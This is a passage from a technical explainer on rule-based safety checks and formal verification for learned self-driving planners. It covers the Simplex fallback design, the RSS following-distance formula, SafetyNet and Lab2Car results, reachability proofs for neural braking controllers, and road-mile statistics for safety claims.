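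4. If it fails, the car follows a fallback trajectory, such as a stop in its lane, which simpler software has prepared.

The planner produces a new trajectory in the next cycle, so the fallback may control the car for only a fraction of a second.

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Its developers designed it in the 1990s to upgrade control software on machines that were already running. A new, unproven controller ran the machine, and a simpler, trusted one took over if the machine neared a state it could not recover from. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the driving rules described below, cites Simplex alongside later work on safety layers for self-driving cars.

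The switch has to happen while the fallback can still work. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 23 m to stop from 50 km/h. If the check steps in when the van is 1.5 seconds away, the car has only 20.8 m left and hits it. For a stationary obstacle, a time threshold T is long enough only if

v ≤ 2a(T − t)

where v is the speed, a the braking rate and t the delay. Here the limit is 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. A fixed threshold that works in a city centre is therefore too late on a faster road, and a better rule calculates the distance the car needs at its current speed.

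### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed such a rule in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), as part of a model they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance chips and software.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway has no escape if the vehicles around it all steer into it. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and can cope with reasonable mistakes by others. Under its five rules, a car must not hit the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where visibility is limited and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing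 another.

To turn the rule about the vehicle ahead into a distance, they consider the worst case they think a driver should reasonably prepare for. The front car brakes as hard as it is likely to. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes no harder than it can guarantee. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
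- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_min, the braking the rear car can guarantee
- b_max, the hardest braking it expects from the front car

During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. Stopping from that speed takes another (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min). The front car covers v_f² / (2b_max) before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

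d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Comparing where the cars stop is enough because the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest at either the start or the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it responds and 55.1 m while braking from 21 m/s. The front car covers 25 m while braking. The minimum distance is about 40.4 m, close to the two-second gap that many drivers learn to keep. If the front car is stationary, its braking distance is zero and the minimum distance rises to about 65.4 m.

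When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car may take up to the response time to react. It must then brake at b_min or harder, or stay stopped if it has already stopped, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this procedure never hits the one ahead. Each dangerous period starts with a gap just large enough for the worst case, so it ends without a collision, and the next one starts under the same conditions. When there are several vehicles nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the lowest.

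*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that cars following RSS do not collide along the direction of travel. The same work produced monitors that detect when a simulated car departs from the model.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds only if the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than b_max. The rear car must also respond within ρ, be able to brake at b_min on the current road surface, and have correct values for both speeds and the gap.

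A front car that hits a stationary lorry stops almost at once, which breaks the assumption about b_max. A rear car following 40.4 m behind hits the wreck at about 51 km/h if it responds as slowly and gently as the model allows. If it instead holds its speed during the response time and then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs only 35 m and stops in time. So the gap often protects the car in cases that the proof doesn't cover, but less so on a wet road.

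RSS doesn't depend on how the planner works, so a developer can let a network choose the trajectory and use the RSS formula to limit how fast the car may approach the vehicle ahead.

### SafetyNet

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, described an early road test of a learned planner with a rule-based check. They worked at Woven Planet, a Toyota company. Their planner learned by imitation from 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. Its input was a list of road users and a map, and the check rejected its trajectory if it failed in any of three ways:

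- The car could not follow it within set limits on acceleration, jerk and steering.
- It ran a red light or stop sign, violated another road user's right of way, or left the drivable surface.
- It overlapped with another road user's predicted position, or came too close in distance or time.

Other software generated possible replacements, which held a speed, kept a distance or made an emergency stop. From those that passed the same tests, the system picked the one closest to the rejected trajectory:

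fallback = τᵢ, where i is the candidate with the smallest ‖τ̄ − τᵢ‖

Here τ̄ is the learned planner's trajectory and τᵢ is a replacement. This keeps the driving smooth, because a small fault leads to a small correction. It also means that when the planner fails to brake, the system tends to choose the gentlest braking that passes the checks, which leaves little margin if the other road user's predicted position is wrong.

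The researchers tested the planner with and without the check in simulations based on another 80 hours of driving. Other road users could brake to avoid the car.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with check |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human had | 213.9 | 277.0 |

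With the check, collisions fell by 95%, but the car still had about one every 217 miles. The researchers counted a collision whenever the car came within 5 cm of another road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road, so some may have been clipped kerbs.

The system then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers, and the fallback controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated collision rate, a drive of that length would average 0.7 collisions, so the test was too short to confirm the improvement.

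In one simulated failure, the planner had already brought the car close to the lane boundary when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. Each trajectory had passed the check, which didn't limit how close the car could get to the boundary. The fallback then left too little room.

Vitelli and colleagues also typically limited acceleration and jerk to less than the car could physically manage, to keep passengers comfortable. Such a limit can cause missed braking if it also applies to emergency stops, as Uber's did in Tempe.

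### Lab2Car

SafetyNet's replacement trajectories all followed a lane, which doesn't work well in places like a crowded hotel forecourt. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Motional that instead treats the learned trajectory as a rough sketch and has a conventional planner compute the final trajectory from it.

Lab2Car first fits a smooth curve through the sketch. It then converts road edges and other road users into limits on where the car may be along that curve and to either side of it. For the distance along the curve, p, the limits at each moment t have the form

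p_lower(t) < p(t) < p_upper(t)

Suppose a car has stopped 30 m ahead of Motional's car, and the learned sketch would move Motional's car 42 m forward in three seconds. Lab2Car sets p_upper, the upper limit on the car's position, to 30 m at every moment. An optimiser then looks for the trajectory within the limits that best balances comfort, risk and similarity to the sketch. Every trajectory within the limits stops short of the stationary car, so Motional's car brakes even though the sketch didn't include braking.

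Heim and colleagues tested Lab2Car with Urban Driver, a planner trained by imitation, in 1,602 simulated scenarios of 30 seconds. In one version, the optimiser followed the planner's sketch and ignored obstacles. In another, called Stay-ahead, it had to avoid other road users but could pass in front of them. Stay-ahead reduced collisions from 0.057 to 0.008 per scenario, or from about 91 to about 13 in total. Because the car also travelled less, averaging 136 m instead of 215 m, collisions fell by 78% per kilometre, compared with 86% per scenario.

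The ride also became less comfortable, with harsh acceleration or braking rising from 0.20 to 0.72 events per scenario. Heim and colleagues suspected that some constraints conflicted, such as when following the sketch meant speeding up but an obstacle required braking. When they stopped requiring the car to match the sketch's timing, it travelled 183 m, but collisions rose to 0.019 and harsh acceleration or braking rose to 1.02.

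On a private track, the team first ran Urban Driver with limits for the road edges but none for other vehicles. The safety driver had to take over twice because the car did not stop for a vehicle ahead. Replaying the data confirmed that the learned trajectory would have ended in a collision. With limits for other vehicles added, the safety driver did not have to take over, but the car slowed or stopped successfully in only six of eight car-following scenarios, compared with all nine cut-ins. The planner repeatedly failed to set off again after stopping, so the team did not take it onto public roads. The public-road test used a conventional planner and covered only 641 m.

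Kenny and colleagues report that Motional later used Lab2Car to run the planner in the cyclist test. They attribute the stop to the car's built-in rules but don't say whether Lab2Car supplied those rules.

### Textbook planners in place of a learned one

If conventional software can correct a learned planner, it may also be able to replace one. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, November 2026) tested this with UniAD, a research end-to-end system from 2023. Look removed UniAD's learned planner and kept its perception and prediction unchanged.

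He built 16 replacements by combining four textbook methods for finding a path with four for setting the speed along it. He ran them in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds cars that stand still, cross the test vehicle's path or steer at it. Across 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the 16 replacements scored higher, and the best scored 41.8.

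Much of the difference seems to come from failing to brake for an obstacle or steer around it. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the best textbook planner hit it 13 times. In one scenario, the car was 20 m ahead, and UniAD's planner kept driving and hit it after four seconds. The textbook planner generally started more slowly, but caution alone doesn't explain its advantage, which was largest where the two planners drove at similar speeds.

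When another car steered at the test vehicle, the textbook planner did no better than the learned one. Both planners relied on UniAD's predictions, which did not include the other car's turn.

The result doesn't show that textbook planners beat learned ones in general. Look tested one learned system, and a newer one scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The simulator also didn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which may have helped planners that swerve around obstacles.

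Look's results on another benchmark, nuPlan, favour combining a learned planner with rules. In nuPlan's hard scenarios with reactive traffic, the learned planner scored 69.2 alone and 82.0 when rules refined its output, while Look's best textbook planner scored 79.3. These planners received perfect information about other road users, which no car on the road has.

### What makers say they deploy

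NVIDIA, which sells computers and driving software to carmakers, describes a layer of deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, around its driving models. A diagram in a product brief (NVIDIA, 2025) shows a design that closely resembles Simplex. A plan from an end-to-end model passes through "safety guardrails", and the car follows either the validated plan or a fallback. A conventional chain of perception, prediction and planning, also shown in the diagram, apparently supplies the fallback.

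Kani, writing for NVIDIA in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, says the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this kind of design, pairing an end-to-end system with a "parallel classical safety stack". Kani emphasises that the CLA had the best overall result in Euro NCAP's 2025 safety tests. Those tests cover crash protection and functions such as automatic emergency braking, so the result is little evidence of how well the classical software catches the learned planner's mistakes.

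NVIDIA's newer driving models, called Alpamayo, also come with "independent safety checks", according to the company's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Converge Digest reports that NVIDIA intends these large models for training smaller models that run in the car, not for carmakers to install directly.

Mobileye still uses RSS, which it has described as the basis of its vehicles' driving policy. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) presents RSS as a set of core safety principles that the system doesn't need to learn. The company also has an arrangement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, in which a primary system proposes what to do, a guardian tests the proposal, and a fallback replaces it if the test fails. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, the aim is that the car can fail only if at least two of these subsystems fail.

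In March 2026, the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for driverless vehicles, as Mobileye (2026) reports. That assessment concerns how the company manages safety and does not prove that RSS prevents crashes.

In these descriptions, neither company gives a figure comparable to SafetyNet's 7.9%, so outsiders can't tell how often the rules overrule the network or how often they fail to when they should.

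### Errors that the planner and the check share

A check that receives the planner's list of objects can't react to a pedestrian who isn't on it. It can also rely on a wrong prediction. In Tempe, Uber's software placed Elaine Herzberg's predicted path outside the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before the impact. A check that compared the car's trajectory with those predictions would have accepted it until then.

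Look's experiment gives a rough idea of how much a second planner can achieve with the same perception. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them (17%), the best textbook planner completed the route, so UniAD's planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Look didn't repeat the runs with perfect perception, so some of those crashes may also have been avoidable.

Even a simple rule can help. In NeuroNCAP, an earlier benchmark that Look cites, a basic braking rule using UniAD's detections scored higher than UniAD's planner.

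A check can avoid some prediction errors by assuming the worst case. Cruise's robotaxi hit a bus because it predicted that the bus's rear section would keep moving. RSS needs only the gap and the measured speeds, and it assumes that the vehicle ahead may brake hard at any moment. If the car and the bus had both been travelling at 9 m/s, the minimum distance would have been about 12 m with the parameters used earlier. If the gap had been 5 m, the check would therefore have made the car drop back before the bus began to slow.

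Catching missed detections requires separate sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. According to NVIDIA, the CLA's second stack is meant to provide redundancy in sensing as well as planning. Different sensors can still fail together, for example when heavy rain degrades both camera images and lidar returns.

### False braking

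A second system that can brake also adds a second source of false alarms. Driving Vision News gives an example from Mobileye in which a camera, a radar and a lidar all cover the same area. If any one of them can trigger braking, unnecessary braking becomes three times as likely.

Requiring two of the three to agree removes most false alarms but misses more hazards. If each sensor independently misses one hazard in 1,000, all three miss the same hazard one time in a billion. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the car misses about three hazards in a million. Voting also works only for yes-or-no decisions. If one subsystem would brake, another would steer left and the third would steer right, there is no majority. Mobileye's guardian avoids this problem because it only accepts or rejects the primary system's plan.

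RSS can also require braking when nobody is in immediate danger. Suppose another car moves into the lane 30 m ahead at the same speed of 20 m/s. The gap is now below the required 40.4 m, so the single-lane rule requires the self-driving car to brake at 4 m/s² for about half a second, until it has slowed to roughly 18 m/s. Many human drivers would ease off the accelerator instead.

Rule-based checks can make braking smoother or rougher. In SafetyNet, uncomfortable braking fell by 92%, probably because the check also rejected the learned planner's jerky trajectories. Uncomfortable braking increased with Lab2Car, so the effect depends on how a system replaces a rejected plan.

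### Cautious settings and traffic

The minimum distance in RSS depends heavily on its parameters. The table uses the earlier example, with both cars travelling at 20 m/s, and changes one assumption at a time. The last column is for traffic in which every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum distance.

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
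| Own guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| Own guaranteed braking of 3 m/s² | 58.8 m | 1,130 |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that traffic cannot flow normally if a car has to treat every vehicle ahead as though it were stationary. Other drivers also tend to move into large gaps, and the car has to drop back each time.

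They propose that regulators set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads and for robotic and human drivers. That would stop companies from competing by assuming stronger brakes or gentler traffic. The trade-off would remain, because a regulator also has to decide how unlikely an event must be before a car may ignore it.

Developers can recover some of the lost progress with more precise rules. In one version of Lab2Car, the car had to yield to everyone predicted to cross its path, and it travelled 112 m on average. When the rules also let it pass safely in front of others, it travelled 136 m without an increase in collisions.

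### Hazards without a rule

A check can enforce only the rules that someone has written. A car could pass all of SafetyNet's legal checks while driving around a stopped school bus or into floodwater. Waymo has described a layer that validates its learned model's output, yet Waymo's cars have driven around stopped school buses and into floodwater.

Vitelli and colleagues reply that a check needs far fewer rules than a complete planner. Developers only have to list what the car must never do, and the learned planner handles everything else, such as how to merge politely or how much to slow for a puddle. A missing rule therefore leaves the car no worse off than it would be without a check, as long as developers don't reduce the planner's training because they expect the check to catch its mistakes.

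The fallback also needs its own rules. Stopping in the lane is usually safe in a city, but not on a level crossing or with a motorcycle close behind. If the only fallback is to stop, the check can make a harmless planner error dangerous.

### Rescues that hide faults

A good check makes a bad planner look safe, as the cyclist test showed. In SafetyNet's simulations, collisions stayed close to zero with the check on, even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets a team test immature planners safely.

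The remedy is to measure the planner separately. Heim and colleagues recommend comparing each learned sketch with the trajectory the car followed, and replaying the drive without the constraints to see what would have happened. Vitelli and colleagues did something similar by sorting through the check's interventions by hand. They found that their planner did not account enough for the size of large vehicles, which explained a near-collision with a bus. They also traced failures to yield at traffic lights to the artificial disturbances they had added during training.

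Heim and colleagues suggest loosening Lab2Car's constraints as a planner improves. Doing so because the number of rescues has fallen is risky, since that number mostly reflects how the planner handles common situations. On roads with few cyclists, a planner that ignores every cyclist might need only one rescue in 1,000 miles.

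## Proving that a learned braking controller stops in time

The proof behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety covers a hand-written rule, which protects the car only if it can overrule the planner. Some researchers instead try to prove that a neural network brakes in time. Such a proof can cover every starting point in a range, while each test drive or simulation covers only one.

In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) trained a network to operate the brakes of a simulated car approaching a stationary vehicle. They then used a program called a verifier to try to prove that the car always keeps enough room to stop. The verifier is part of NNV, a public tool from Vanderbilt University that *NNV* (2020) describes more fully.

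### The braking network

The network receives the car's speed and its distance to the stationary vehicle fifteen times a second. Two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 neurons, turn these into a braking force between 0 and 1. The network has about 1,700 parameters. A second network, with 80 neurons, converts the braking force into a deceleration.

The researchers trained the braking network by reinforcement learning on 1,000 approaches in the CARLA simulator, each starting about 100 m from the vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h. They penalised collisions according to the force of the impact, as well as stops too far from the vehicle. In one run after training, the car started 97.3 m away at 92 km/h and stopped 8.5 seconds later, 1.9 m short of the vehicle.

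For the proof, they replaced CARLA with two equations:

d′ = d − v·Δt

v′ = v − b·Δt

Here d is the distance, v the speed, b the deceleration and Δt the time step of 1/15 s. The symbols d′ and v′ are the distance and speed one step later.

### Following every possible car at once

Reachability analysis calculates all the states a system could reach from a set of starting states. For the braking car, a state is a distance and a speed. Calculating the exact set is often too slow, so most verifiers calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no collision, no car that obeys the equations can collide. If it does, the result is uncertain, because the collision may be among the added states that the car can't reach.

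Suppose the car is 20 to 22 m from an obstacle and travelling at 9.5 to 10 m/s. The verifier calculates the weakest and strongest braking that the network could choose anywhere in that range, say 3 and 5 m/s². It then moves the whole set forward by 0.1 s, updating the position with the old speed:

- The speed is now between 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0 m/s and 10 − 0.3 = 9.7 m/s.
- The distance is now between 20 − 1.0 = 19.0 m and 22 − 0.95 = 21.05 m.

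If the network always braked at 3 m/s² or more, even the fastest car would stop within 10² / (2 × 3) = 16.7 m, or 17.2 m with this step-by-step update, short of an obstacle 20 m away. But the 3 m/s² minimum is guaranteed only for the first set of states, and the network might release the brakes at 12 m. The verifier therefore has to run each new set of states through the network and recalculate the braking limits.

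### Why the overestimate grows

Suppose the network brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m away, at 3 m/s² from 22 m away, and proportionally in between. A car that starts 20 m away at 10 m/s slows to 9.5 m/s after 0.1 s. A verifier that stores only the range of possible distances and the range of possible speeds also includes a car 19.0 m away at 9.7 m/s. No car can reach that state, because only a car that started further away would have braked so weakly.

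These impossible cars accumulate over time. Even if the braking limits stayed at 3 and 5 m/s², after one second the range of distances would be 3.4 m wide, up from 2 m, and the range of speeds would be 2.5 m/s wide, up from 0.5 m/s. A wider set usually also produces wider braking limits, which widen the next set further. Eventually the set may include a car that has hardly braked, and the proof then fails even if every real run would be safe.

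Tran and colleagues limited this growth with star sets, which describe a set of states x as

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is a central state, each v is a direction in which the state can vary, and linear constraints limit the values of α. The starting set in the example has a distance of 21 + α₁ and a speed of 9.75 + 0.25α₂, with both α values between −1 and 1. The braking is 4 − α₁. One step later:

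d′ = 20.025 + α₁ − 0.025α₂

v′ = 9.35 + 0.1α₁ + 0.25α₂

The ranges are the same as before, but the two equations share α₁ and α₂. A speed of 9.7 m/s requires both to be 1, which puts the car 21 m away, so the set no longer includes the impossible car at 19.0 m.

This method is exact as long as the network's output changes linearly with its inputs. Each hidden neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes on the total when it is positive. When a set of states includes both cases, the verifier splits the set in two and follows each piece separately. The number of pieces can grow with every step, so Tran and colleagues also tried a faster version that encloses all the pieces in a single box after each step. For 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds of driving, the exact version took 831 seconds on their computer and the faster one 104 seconds, with almost the same result. Two older methods,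 which lost the link between speed and braking, gave useless results after two steps.

Other tools split the starting set before they begin. A verifier could analyse cars at 20 to 21 m separately from cars at 21 to 22 m and get tighter braking limits for each group. The proof then has to succeed for both. Splitting takes much more computation when a system has many variables, since dividing each of four variables into ten parts gives 10,000 combinations. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from a yearly competition for verification tools, in which one tool split the starting set of a small drone into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour to verify five seconds of flight.

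The training method can also make a network easier to verify. In the same competition, a tool called CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary network that steered a robot around an obstacle, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single states.

### What the braking proof established

Tran and colleagues defined safety by the time to collision rather than by the absence of a collision. The time to collision, calculated from the car's present speed and acceleration, had to stay longer than the time the car would need to stop with full braking. They estimated this stopping time as v/12.5, which is two seconds at 25 m/s. At that speed, a car that is not yet braking needs 50 m to satisfy the rule, twice its stopping distance under full braking.

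They proved that the rule holds for 60 steps, or four seconds, for every car that starts 97 to 97.5 m away at 25.2 to 25.5 m/s (about 91 to 92 km/h). A car that held its speed would break the rule in less than two seconds, so the proof shows that the network brakes.

However, the proof doesn't show that the car stops. It covers only four seconds, and the car took 8.5 seconds to stop in the simulated run. At the end of the four seconds, full braking could still prevent a collision, but the proof doesn't establish that the network would brake fully. To prove that the car stops, the verifier would have to continue until every car in the set had a speed of zero.

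For other starting distances, the researchers also searched for the highest speed at which they could prove that the rule holds over 50 steps. The last column of the table, added for comparison, gives the highest speed from which a car braking steadily at 6 m/s² would stop within the shorter distance.

| Starting distance | Highest speed proved safe | Speed from which 6 m/s² is enough |
|---|---|---|
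| 10–20 m | 4 m/s | 11 m/s |
| 40–50 m | 10 m/s | 22 m/s |
| 60–70 m | 19 m/s | 27 m/s |
| 90–100 m | 26 m/s | 33 m/s |

At 40 to 50 m, the proof covers speeds only up to 36 km/h, although ordinary firm braking could stop a car from 79 km/h. The network may brake too late at these distances, since its training approaches all began about 100 m away. Or it may brake in time, but the overestimate is too large to prove it. The verifier's results can't show which explanation is correct, because it returns only "safe" or "uncertain" and never "unsafe".

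The rule also says nothing about false braking. A network that stopped the car on an empty road would satisfy it perfectly.

### The cruise-control benchmark

The yearly ARCH competition includes a related problem, in which a network controls the speed of a car following another. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. The following car starts at about 30 m/s, between 79 and 100 m behind a car travelling at about 32 m/s, which then begins to slow at about 2 m/s². The tools have to prove that for five seconds the gap stays above

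10 + 1.4v

metres, where v is the following car's speed. At 30 m/s, the required gap is 52 m.

In 2019, Tran and colleagues proved this for a network of the same size by dividing the lead car's starting positions into ten ranges. The proof took about 51 minutes in total. Sasaki and colleagues report that all four tools participating in the 2026 competition verified the benchmark, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. Faster computers explain part of the improvement. The fastest tool, immrax, also solved a slightly different problem, because it assumed that the network adjusts the speed continuously rather than every 0.1 seconds.

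But this benchmark is a weak test of braking, because a network that never braked would pass it. Under its equations, a following car that held 30.2 m/s would still have a gap of about 67 m after five seconds, above the required 52 m.

Tran and colleagues also simulated the lead car starting only 54 to 60 m ahead, and found violations for all four networks they tested, even though the following car did brake. At the original distances, they proved their 100-neuron network safe for all ten ranges, but a 200-neuron network for only five. They found no violations when they simulated the other five, so the larger network may be just as safe but harder to verify.

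### Larger networks and other drivers

No network in the 2026 competition had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Even Motional's small DriveIRL planner has about 50 times as many parameters as the braking network. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the best current solvers still can't handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion found in real autonomous systems.

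Verifiers can analyse larger networks in isolation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports on a separate competition for this task. Such a proof might show that a network always brakes at 3 m/s² or more for a given set of inputs, but not where the car is 50 steps later or whether the network's inputs are still in that set.

A proof for traffic must also assume limits on what other drivers can do. The other vehicle in the braking benchmark never moves, and the lead car in the cruise-control benchmark follows a script. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) applies reachability analysis to emergency braking with two or three vehicles whose reaction times and braking can vary. Its verifier proved some scenarios safe and calculated how severe the crash could be in others.

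Wide limits on other drivers' behaviour quickly make a proof impossible. If a car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and may brake at 0 to 8 m/s², it could be anywhere along a 35 m stretch of road after three seconds. Narrower limits make the proof easier, but a real driver is more likely to exceed them.

### Putting a camera into the proof

Engineers have trouble stating what they want to prove about a network that receives camera images. An image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours contains 196,608 numbers, and most combinations of those numbers don't resemble anything on a road, a difficulty that *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) points out. Nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show a car 5 m ahead, which would have to include every car, type of weather and background.

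*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) describes one solution, which is to replace the camera with another neural network. Researchers train an image generator on pictures labelled with the state of the system. The generator produces an image from a state, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a few extra numbers that represent everything else that affects the picture. Together, the generator and the braking controller form one large network with only a few inputs, and a verifier can analyse it.

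*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) verifies an emergency-braking system with a vision network. An earlier method divided the possible states into a grid of cells and bounded the controller's output for each cell. After each step, it marked every cell the car might have entered as wholly reachable, even if the car could reach only one corner. In the paper's illustration, this method marks nine cells as reachable after two steps, although the states the car could actually reach cover an area smaller than three cells.

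Cai and colleagues added the car's equations of motion to the combined network, so the verifier can track how the car's braking depends on its state. They also joined several copies of this network end to end, one for each time step, so the verifier can analyse several steps before it has to round the result to whole cells. On the braking system, the earlier method could not prove that any state was safe, while the new one could analyse whole sets of states. They describe their work as the first reachability analysis of a complete control loop that includes convolutional and transformer layers, which are common in modern vision networks.

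The proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include a lorry on its side or a car in low sun. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. Engineers now have a precise specification instead of an impossible one, but they still need evidence that the generated images include what a real camera would record.

### Newer methods

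Later work disagrees about how much variety the image generator should have. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that the proof is difficult partly because the generator's extra numbers encourage varied images, while a proof needs a narrow set. It therefore uses a generator that draws one image for each state. To tighten the result, it splits the starting set where the two halves lead the controller to act most differently. The proof becomes easier, but it covers only one appearance of the road for each state.

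*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the variation. Its procedure divides the starting states into cells and first simulates many runs from each, because simulation takes little compute and finds most of the failures. It then applies reachability analysis, splitting cells further where necessary. It also works backward from the unsafe states to find the states that could lead to them.

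In 2019, Tran and colleagues considered such backward analysis almost impossible for neural network controllers. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis to reduce the computing required.

Akinwande and colleagues try to verify complete control loops as quickly as other tools verify isolated networks. Their program, CLIPPER, represents the controller and the motion of the system as one graph covering all the time steps. Where the limits are too loose, it can split either a neuron's possible behaviour or the approximation of the motion, and it analyses many of the resulting cases in parallel on graphics processors. They report significant improvements over earlier tools.

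For networks that remain too large, the latest version of NNV offers a weaker result. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode that runs the network on a sample of inputs and calculates limits that should contain its output with a stated probability. The computation required depends on how long the network takes to run, not on its internal structure. Because this evidence is statistical, a rare input could still make the network fail to brake.

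### Assumptions that a road can break

The braking proof covers a car that starts at 25.2 to 25.5 m/s, 97 to 97.5 m from a stationary vehicle, has exact measurements of its distance and speed, and moves according to the two equations with the deceleration the networks produce. For the next four seconds, the car always has more time before a collision than it would need to stop with full braking. A real car could violate these conditions in several ways.

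The proof assumes that the car has already detected the vehicle. In Tempe, Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg but predicted the wrong path for her. Motional's experimental planner had no usable input for cyclists. A perfect braking network would not have helped in either case, because it would have received the wrong distance or none. Researchers can account for small measurement errors by enlarging the set at every step, but no reasonable enlargement accounts for a cyclist missing from the input.

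The starting range is also narrow. If a van changes lanes and reveals a stopped car 40 m ahead, the self-driving vehicle is outside that range. The table of other distances covers some of these situations, but at 40 to 50 m it only covers speeds up to 10 m/s.

The assumed brakes are unusually strong. Full braking at 12.5 m/s² is about 1.3 g, whereas police measured a maximum of 0.92 g on the road where Uber's car crashed. From 25 m/s, a car braking at the measured rate needs about 35 m to stop instead of 25 m, and on a wet road it would need more. The second equation also no longer holds on a road that reduces the effect of the brakes.

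The equations also assume that each braking decision changes the speed in the same step, but real brakes take time to respond. At 25.5 m/s, the car travels almost 13 m during a half-second delay, and in the simulated run it stopped with only 1.9 m to spare. The network might respond to the shorter distance by braking harder, but the proof doesn't cover that. A change in timing reversed a result in the ARCH competition, where three tools proved that a network controlling a pendulum met its specification, but immrax, which assumed continuous control, found a violation.

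The network in the car may also differ from the one in the proof. Engineers often round a network's adjustable numbers so that it runs faster on a small computer, which slightly changes its output. NNV can now include a range of possible rounding errors in a proof, but Tumlin and colleagues note that it doesn't yet model the rounded arithmetic the computer does when running the network.

A car can check some of these assumptions as it drives. If its measured deceleration is weaker than the equations predict, or its distance and speed fall outside the range the proof covers, it can switch to a fallback while there is still room to stop. Tran and colleagues planned to study this kind of check next. Such a check can't detect an obstacle that is missing from the sensor data, because the car's measurements would still match the equations.

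## Testing, road miles and safety standards

No tool can yet formally verify a production car's planner in traffic, so companies have to use samples of its behavior to argue that it is safe. They count road miles, score the planner on benchmarks and simulate rare dangers. A planner that sometimes fails to brake can still do well on all three.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The US rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If r is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

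P(no death) = (1 − r)ⁿ

A long run without a death could be luck. For 95% confidence, the run has to be so long that a car with the human death rate would complete it only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

With r = 1.09 / 100,000,000, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The 170 million driverless miles that Waymo reported in May 2026 are still too few.

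A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by completing 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Some safety claims could require hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Less serious outcomes happen more often, so they take fewer miles to measure:

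| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
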